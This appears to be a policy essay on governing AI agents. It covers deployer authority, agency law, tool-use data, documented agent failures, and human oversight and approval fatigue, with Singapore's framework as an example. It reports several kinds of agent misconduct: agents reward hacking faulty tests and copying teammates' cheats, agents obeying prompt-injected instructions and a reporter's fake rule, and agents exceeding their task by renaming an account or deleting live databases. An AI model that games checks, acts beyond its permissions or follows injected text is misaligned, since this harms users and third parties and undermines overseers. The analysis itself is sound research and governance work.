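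Outside checks can help a good deal. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to locate mistakes. When they let it choose among several attempts at each task in a set of computer-use tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method works on a benchmark, where a bad attempt does no harm, but the care home cannot place four orders with the pharmacy and keep the best one. Irreversible actions therefore rule out one of the better remedies for compounding errors.

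Some failures come from how an agent's actions connect, even when each action is ordinary. Wang and colleagues describe a test in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It also had evidence that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues found such evidence in 72% of 95 failed runs, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the transcripts, so these percentages are rough.

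### What the developer cannot see

The care home decides whether its agent can only read Mrs Novak's medication record, can also order medication for her, or can order for every resident. An agent that orders for every resident can repeat one mistake across the whole home. The model is the same in all three cases, and its developer may not know which level of access the care home chose.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) lists what a model provider does not always know about a particular action: the local regulations, the contract behind it, the status of the other party, the organisation's chain of approval and the commercial damage if it goes wrong. Wang concludes that the organisation that deploys the agent and bears the consequences should have the final say over high-impact actions. The paper also promotes Wang's own system for giving deployers that control, but the list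 is persuasive without it.

An agent that works well with one group of customers can do badly with another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to have its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. With improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

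Context matters for content as well. A dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child, and a chatbot's developer doesn't know who is asking. But a reader can supply some of the missing context, while a pharmacy's ordering software uses only the context somebody has built into it.

The hard case is a model that is dangerous wherever it is deployed. If a model is good at breaking into computer networks, its developer will probably find out before any customer does, and the customer's knowledge of its own business adds little. Zexun Wang accepts that developers should keep strong authority over the release of such capabilities. Deployers also lack some of the information they need. A care home, for example, knows its residents but not how often the model behind its agent confuses two prescriptions.

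### Acting with someone else's authority

An agent needs somebody's logins, payment details or system permissions to do its work. When the care home's agent places an order, the pharmacy treats it as the home's order. Kolt analyses this using agency law, the part of the common law that deals with people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. The *Restatement*, an authoritative summary of that law in the United States, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Kolt therefore borrows the law's concepts without assuming that its rules apply.

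One of those concepts is the gap between what an agent is able to do and what it is authorized to do. A lawyer with access to a client's money is able to spend it on many things but is authorized to spend it only on the client's business. Software permissions leave the same gap. In the simulated company, the agent could rename users because it had an administrator account, although its task was to ask a question and set up some code.

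Instructions rarely cover every choice an agent will have to make. In an example Kolt uses, somebody tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves the agent to choose the website, goods, customers and sales methods. Human agents face vague instructions too, but they have reasons to be careful, since they can lose their pay, licence or freedom. A fine won't deter software unless its developers have trained it to value money, and Kolt warns that such training would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The law can still put pressure on the people behind the agent.

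Third parties are worse placed than the user, because they didn't choose the agent and may not know it exists. An agent that follows its user's wishes perfectly can still harm third parties, for instance by charging some customers unfairly high prices. Agents can also delegate work to other agents. AutoGPT, an experimental agent from 2023, could already create further agents to help with its tasks. Under the common law, a human agent may usually appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

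A system that only produces text can also make a company liable, as Air Canada's chatbot did. But the customer in that case had read the text and relied on it, and the airline could have prevented the harm by correcting a sentence. Mrs Novak never sees the order that her care home's agent places, so she can't doubt it or rely on it.

### Controls on outputs

If these premises hold, a label or a takedown rule will often come too late or reach someone who had no part in the decision. However, every action an agent takes through a tool starts as text in a fixed format, and a filter on that text can block the action before it happens. Filtering tool calls is in one respect easier than policing content, because a harmful sentence can take any form.

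The filter needs more than the text, however. Whether "order 10 mg tablets for Mrs Novak" is correct depends on her current prescription, and whether "delete this directory" is harmless depends on whether a backup exists. Someone has to connect the filter to those facts and decide what the agent is allowed to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment of action, what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. A filter that checks all of that controls actions, even if it still works by reading text. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking each call against narrow permissions before it runs, asking a person to confirm actions with lasting outside effects, and keeping records that investigators can use.

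For some agents, controls on outputs may still be nearly enough. An agent that searches the web and writes a report may take hundreds of actions while changing almost nothing, so the reader of the report remains the main safeguard. The same is true of a coding agent that works on an isolated copy of the code until a programmer accepts its changes.

### Kind or degree?

Agents differ from content generators only in degree when it comes to irreversible effects, compounding errors and dependence on their surroundings. A chatbot's output can have all three, and a deployer can reduce them in an agent with backups, shorter tasks and fewer tools. Agents usually have more of each, which is reason enough for stricter controls in many settings.

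One difference in kind is that an action can take effect without a reader. A chatbot's answer has no further effect until someone or something uses it, however careless its users are. Another is that systems that act hold permissions. A content generator without tools has no login or bank account to use, although its words can bind a company and hurt third parties.

Lifts move without anyone reading an output first, and banks' payment software has had access to accounts for decades. AI agents are new in combining both features with steps that nobody chose in advance. They are not limited to a fixed set of movements, as a lift is, and they do not risk losing a job over how they do it, as an employee does.

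We also can't tell how much governance a system needs from the difference in kind between acting and producing content. A companion chatbot used by a lonely 14-year-old is more dangerous than an agent that can only book meeting rooms.

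## What do AI agents do today, and how do they fail?

How much governance agents need depends on what people use them for and how they go wrong. No one can watch all agents at work because the records are spread across thousands of companies, so Stein counted the tools developers publish for agents. The study covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, which appeared between November 2024 and February 2026.

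Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools, such as a ticket search, read data. Reasoning tools analyse or plan, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools made up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of developer downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months.

Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are harder to govern than narrow ones. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, and a company can block it or require approval. Permission to use a browser lets an agent download malware as well as the documents it needs.

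Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools but only about 5% of server downloads. Outside finance, where payment tools were multiplying, Stein found few tools from established companies for high-stakes work. There were some for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but the medical tools typically handled lesser tasks such as processing images and did not authorise prescriptions.

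These figures have several weaknesses. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers and had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. The data also leave out private tools, which companies build for their own systems, and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. A bank or hospital could therefore run hundreds of agents without appearing in the data. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect developers trying things out. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses, IT tools had a share of about 80% instead of 90%.

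The sorting was also imperfect, since human experts agreed with the model's choice between perception, reasoning and action only 81% of the time. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, because errors of that size could shift the percentages by several points but would be unlikely to produce a rise from 27% to 65% unless the model's mistakes had changed a great deal over the period.

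### A shopkeeper that gave things away

Some agents fail because they are bad at the job. Among the best-documented examples is the vending business that Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, message customers and change prices. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

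Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for dangerous items. It was much worse at making money. Six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cost $15 online, but when a customer offered $100 for them, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

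On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic still doesn't know why this happened.

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It could also see what it had paid for each item, and a person still had to approve its purchases.

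The second agent, which Anthropic installed as "CEO", helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

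Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system. The newspaper's director of data journalism invented a company rule, told Claudius that it was breaking the rule, and said it had to stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero, according to the *Journal* passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. The trial ended after three weeks, as Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*.

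Better models and stricter procedures fixed much of the ordinary shopkeeping, but Claudius remained an easy target for people who wanted something for nothing. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. These trials used models that are now old. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that the company's shop agent was "really good" at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at once. He thought AI could already run a vending business but was five years from running health care, because of regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world.

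### Acting before checking

An agent can refund the right customer the right amount and still have worked badly if it never checked that a refund was due. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SafeActBench, to catch this. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent has to find the charge and confirm that it is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. If the agent instead reads the record of another charge for the same amount, the refund may be correct, but the agent had no grounds for it. A care home agent that reorders 5 mg tablets without opening the current prescription also acts without grounds, and its order will be wrong once the doctor changes the dose.

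SafeActBench has 656 invented cases from six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. A fixed program checks the log of each run to see what the agent had established before it acted. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two harnesses (the software that runs the model's tool calls), and ran every case three times. The ten set-ups had these success rates:

| Task | Cases | Lowest to highest success rate |
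|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a proposed action should go ahead | 86 | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigate, then correctly take no action | 175 | 34.3–72.6% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3–61.1% |
| Take several actions in a fixed chain | 132 | 12.1–65.2% |
| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 34.1–65.9% |

The best set-up, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2% of all cases. On identical cases, three set-ups were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to judge an action, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and carry it out themselves. A regulator who tested these systems by asking them questions would greatly overestimate how well they act.

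The agents' failures came mostly from acting too soon rather than from being unable to use their tools. In the one-action cases, agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act. When they waited for the evidence, they did the right thing at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten set-ups, and 83% of the time in the other.

Lin and colleagues also reran three of the set-ups on 43 of the cases with one decisive record made unavailable. The agents acted less often, but still went ahead in about half the runs. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe made no clear difference. Oddly, the agents became more cautious when the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the missing record. With two of the set-ups, the number of cases in which the agent acted fell from 23 to six. The conflict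 between the claim and the missing record seems to have held them back more than the missing record alone. In a care home, an instruction such as "never order without checking" would probably have little effect. Ordering software that rejects any order without a current prescription attached would be safer.

The benchmark fails a case if the agent misses a single check, even when the outcome is right, so its percentages are not rates of harm. Two of the five models were "Flash" versions, which developers usually make for speed and low cost, and stronger models have appeared since. However, the cases are simpler and tidier than work in a real office, with records the agent can look up if it tries.

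### The wrong database

Programmers usually keep at least two copies of a database, a test copy for trying out changes and a live copy that serves customers. Emptying the test copy is routine, but running the same command on the live copy can stop a business. Often, only the address and password in a settings file determine which copy a command reaches.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it, as Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). The title means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame", which is how the agent told the developer. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions, so no safeguard outside the model prevented it from deleting the customers' records.

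Agents' speed makes their errors harder to stop. In April, the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching the screen to intervene (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*).

Administrators have long denied test programs access to live data, limited who can delete that data, and kept backups out of reach of the accounts that can delete it. Some of the bugs are old too. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes an agent's deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026 to an error with junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. If an agent or an ordinary script follows a junction instead of removing it, it deletes the contents of the folder the junction points to.

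An agent adds risk because it chooses its own steps and may delete something during an unrelated task. Its permissions therefore have to account for the most harmful step it might choose, not only the task it was given.

### Orders from strangers

An agent can also do harm because someone other than its user has told it to. The user's request, the text of a web page and the result of a tool call all reach the model in one stream of tokens, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. If a stranger hides an instruction in an email or document that the agent reads, the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

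*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on tool use among them to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". In these attacks, the agent gives outside material the trust it owes to the person it works for. The reporter's fake rule in the vending trial was an overt case of the same problem, since Claudius could not tell who had the authority to set prices.

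Stein points out that an agent's tools affect the danger of prompt injection in two ways. An agent that browses the open web is more likely to come across hostile instructions, and it can carry them out only if it has tools to act. Criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the care home, an agent that reads emails from outside and places orders could both receive hostile instructions and act on them. Taking away either ability would remove much of the risk but make the agent less useful.

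According to Chu, an agent with long-term memory may store a corrupted note during a routine web search and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session, when nothing in that day's log looks unusual. Tool descriptions can also carry hidden instructions, which the model reads when deciding which tool to call. Chu argues that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack on another part, so a filter on incoming emails doesn't protect the memory or the list of tools. A single person classified the papers in Chu's survey, and the search left out most industry reports, but the underlying weakness doesn't depend on how the papers are counted.

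### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each one session of a model. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, sample size and analysis before running them.

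Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test was faulty because it expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

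Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid told lone agents, in one sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it.

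Catching the cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it also cheated. Warnings worked much better early on. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of its teammates cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.

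Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings kept the share at 12%.

Agents may have treated the label as permission, since changing only the label changed how many of them copied the cheat. They could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why many copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. A company could address the first by stopping its checks from approving bad work, and the second by removing bad work from places where other agents will read it. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work, but did not test whether deleting rejected cheats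 stops other agents from copying them.

The results may not apply to other models or other kinds of work. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about four-fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

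A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna by itself would have concluded that it rarely cheats. With the same rule in its instructions, the model cheated almost every time once it could see that a teammate had got away with it. Tests of single agents can therefore miss risks that appear when a deployer connects several of them.

### Agents that work as intended

In deliberate misuse, the agent does what a malicious user wants. The clearest recent measurement concerns computer intrusion. In December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, which is part of the British government, had given the network stronger security than its earlier test networks and had not deliberately planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol,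 failed in every attempt.

No model had completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours.

The conditions of the December test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result is best read as a measure of what someone could do with the model if it had no safeguards and they met no resistance. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50 in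 computing. The result still led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

An agent that plans well and recovers from its mistakes would run the vending shop better, but the same abilities make it more useful to a criminal. Developers therefore can't rely on better models to prevent misuse, and have to control who can use the strongest ones and for what.

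### Incidents per action

None of this evidence shows how often agents cause harm, because there are no reliable public counts of harmful incidents or of the actions agents take.

Lists of incidents are growing, but they don't show how often agents cause damage unless we also know how many actions agents took. Cyera, which sells data security, collected 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents did damage without any attacker. If those came from a million actions, agents caused damage about once in every 5,300. If they came from a billion, the rate was about one in 5.3 million. The first rate would be alarming for an agent with access to medical records, while the second might be lower than the rate in many human offices. Stein's download data don't count actions, so they can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

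The number of incidents is uncertain too. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, while a dramatic loss makes the news. In October 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season. Wrong orders and altered records attract less attention, and some go unnoticed.

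Benchmarks have a known number of attempts, but researchers choose the tasks, often because they are hard. A developer can get closer to real work by replaying it. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to test whether GPT-6 Astra stays within what it is authorised to do. This test also has a known number of attempts, but it covers only OpenAI's programming, and OpenAI sells the model it was testing.

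A useful error rate would separate actions by type, because reading a file and deleting one carry very different risks. It would also include mistakes that a person or a filter stopped in time. And it would need to be compared with the error rate of people who do the same work. Human administrators also delete live databases, and a care home deciding whether to let an agent order Mrs Novak's tablets has to compare the agent with the nurses who order them now.

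## Can people oversee systems that act?

If the care home lets an agent order medicine, it has to decide how its staff will keep control. A nurse could approve every order before it goes out, let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, or read through the day's orders in the evening. The home could also set limits before the agent starts, such as connecting the agent to ordering software that accepts only drugs on a resident's current prescription.

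| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Any harmful action that the reviewer recognises | Errors the reviewer misses, and harm from several steps that each look fine |
| Watching and interrupting | The rest of a task that is going wrong | An action that is over before anyone reacts |
| Reviewing afterwards | Repeats of a mistake, and lasting damage if someone can still undo it | The first irreversible mistake |
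| Setting limits in advance | Every action outside the limits, at any speed | Mistakes inside the limits |

Only the first puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, because only there does the action wait for a person.

### What people do with real agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some idea of how much oversight agents get. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

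People were less involved in longer, more complex tasks, where errors have the most room to compound. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

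Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, the stretches of work between its starting and stopping, while experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

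That reading is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. As The Decoder pointed out, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, and nobody knows how many of those turns they watched. Some interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

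The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty. An agent that has mistaken Mrs Novak's old 10 mg prescription for the current one has no reason to ask.

The study covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect most of the underlying data. In the checks they could do, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved. The reported shares with a person involved are therefore upper bounds on what the records show, although customers may also review an agent's work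 where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. Counting calls also gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample, so the 0.8% may be far too low for a pharmacy or a bank.

### Two minutes per action

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 333 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 42 people. If only the irreversible actions need review, and they make up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's sample, one person could check all 80 in two hours and 40 minutes.

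The saving depends on knowing which 80 they are. Let $N$ be the number of actions, $t$ the time per check and $r$ the share that is irreversible. A filter flags a share $s$ of the irreversible actions and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the others. The daily review time $T$ and the number of irreversible actions that nobody reviews, $M$, are

$$T = tN\,[\,rs + (1-r)f\,], \qquad M = Nr(1-s)$$

A filter that finds 90% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest still misses eight irreversible actions a day, or about 2,900 a year. It also sends the reviewer 198 false alarms along with the 72 real cases, so the work takes nine hours a day instead of under three. Because nearly three-quarters of the requests are harmless, the reviewer learns that approving is usually right.

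Real filters will make such mistakes, because reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. In the care home, a filter would probably class an edit to the medication schedule as reversible, since anyone can change the entry back. But if the morning shift has already given Mrs Novak the tablet, correcting the entry won't undo the dose.

People at companies that use agents heavily are already short of time to oversee them. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, summarises a study that Anthropic published in October about its own workforce. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees who had started them. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half of their working week.

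According to Fortin, interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, makes the weaker claim that 80% of delays came from waiting for people. On either account, an agent sits idle for every extra minute a reviewer spends on its request, so a company that wants more from its agents will be tempted to hurry its reviewers.

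### When approval becomes a formality

Automation bias means trusting a machine too much, often because it has usually been right. It gets worse as agents improve, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct orders in a row has good reason to expect another. Approval fatigue is a related problem in which people who face too many requests stop paying attention to them.

Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless.

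Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%) that Anthropic knew to be dangerous. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the classifier the default for several of its plans. The testers were paid to take part, so they may have cared less than developers protecting their own files. The classifier's catch rate also needs to be considered alongside its false alarms, because a program that blocked every command would catch 100%. These doubts affect the comparison between people and software more than they affect the decline from 17% to 5%, which involves only people.

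Expertise may not stop a reviewer from deferring to an agent either. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. When the analysts had to make a judgement, the agent favoured an option selected at random, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Because the selection was random, the quality of the agent's preferences can't explain such frequent agreement. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an organisation that expected an independent second opinion from its analysts would have got much less than that.

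The software company Unless argues in *Approval is not oversight* (2026) that approving each action is "a queue, and people learn to clear queues". It prefers limits that people set in advance and the system enforces. In its February study, Anthropic likewise advises policymakers against requiring approval for every action, saying this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. Both companies sell AI products and gain from fewer interruptions. Anthropic's alternative would also be harder to enforce, because an inspector can easily check that software has an approval step but not that anyone is paying attention.

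There is still a good case for human approval. A nurse may know that the doctor changed Mrs Novak's dose this morning, even though nobody has updated the record. The agent can't know this, and neither can a classifier that reads the same record. People also seem to engage more when they are asked about something worth their attention. Hyrax notes that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but users can see the whole job in a plan and almost none of it in a request to run one command.

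The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through, and a person might catch some of those. But if the reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, and people and software made their mistakes independently, the second check would only reduce the share missed from 11% to about 9.5%. Fewer requests would help, but even the early-session figure of 17% is poor, so the reviewer also needs better information, such as Mrs Novak's current prescription next to an order for her.

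Approval also gives an organisation a named person who answers for the decision, but this is a benefit only if that person had a fair chance to refuse. A nurse who has to clear 300 of an agent's requests in a shift takes the blame for its errors but has little power to prevent them. A legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act for high-risk systems, would achieve little in her case. Approval makes most sense for a small number of high-stakes actions where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't.

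### Limits that work without a reviewer

The basic limit is what security engineers call least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The care home's agent may need to read prescriptions and order repeat medication, but it doesn't need to change a prescription. If it has no tool for changing prescriptions, nobody has to watch for unwanted changes. The home could similarly cap each order at €50, and cap all orders together at €200 a day because 20 small mistakes can cost as much as one large one.

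A delay gives people time to stop an action before it becomes irreversible. The home's software could hold each order for an hour before sending it, so that a nurse can cancel it. The wait matters little for a routine repeat order but could be dangerous for an urgent antibiotic, and it achieves nothing if nobody checks the queue. An undo function lets people reverse an action after it has happened, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Undoing anything that has left the home requires someone else's cooperation. The home can restore its own schedule at any time, but it can cancel a sent order only until the pharmacy's deadline.

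Reviewers and investigators depend on logs, though logs don't directly prevent anything. A useful log records each tool call and its result, the information the agent relied on, and the person whose authority it used. If a care home's log shows only "ordered 28 tablets, 10 mg", staff can see what the agent ordered but not that it took the dose from an old prescription.

Logs also have to show which agent acted. If the care home's agent uses a nurse's password, the pharmacy can't tell its orders from hers, and the home can't cut off the agent without locking her out too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends that every agent have its own identity. The organisation can link that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and should record whether the agent is acting independently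 or for a particular user. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.

Existing identity systems are not fully suited to AI agents. IMDA explains that most of them fix permissions in advance and assume a single individual behind each login. An agent may need different permissions for each task, act for several people with different rights, or create other agents that act on its behalf.

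Limits on an agent take work to maintain, and users who find them too inconvenient may remove them altogether. Claude Code has a sandbox, an isolated environment where its tools can't do dangerous things, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who tire of both the sandbox and the approval requests can turn the requests off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

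Even well-maintained limits can allow a mistaken order. If Mrs Novak's record lists both 5 mg and 10 mg as current, an order for the 10 mg tablets satisfies the prescription check and the spending cap.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has turned much of this into official guidance. Josephine Teo, the country's digital minister, launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. According to Conventus Law, following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It has four dimensions:

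1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation picks suitable tasks and restricts the agent's tools, data and autonomy. It considers, among other things, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can easily reverse the changes.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** Managers, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers each get defined responsibilities, and people approve actions at significant checkpoints.
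3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** Developers test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** Users learn what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they remain responsible for.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, so it reserves human approval for certain checkpoints. These cover cases such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, like choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and clear, and if the request is complex, such as a plan, it may be better to let the person edit it than to offer only a choice between accepting and refusing.

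The framework warns about automation bias and also treats it as something to measure. It recommends that organisations train reviewers to recognise common failures and regularly audit whether their oversight still works. The care home could run such an audit by occasionally putting deliberately wrong test orders in the queue and counting how many the nurses catch, with a later block to keep the orders from reaching the pharmacy. It would then have its own figure to compare with the 13.6%. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May, adding case studies on topics including automation bias and systems with several agents (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

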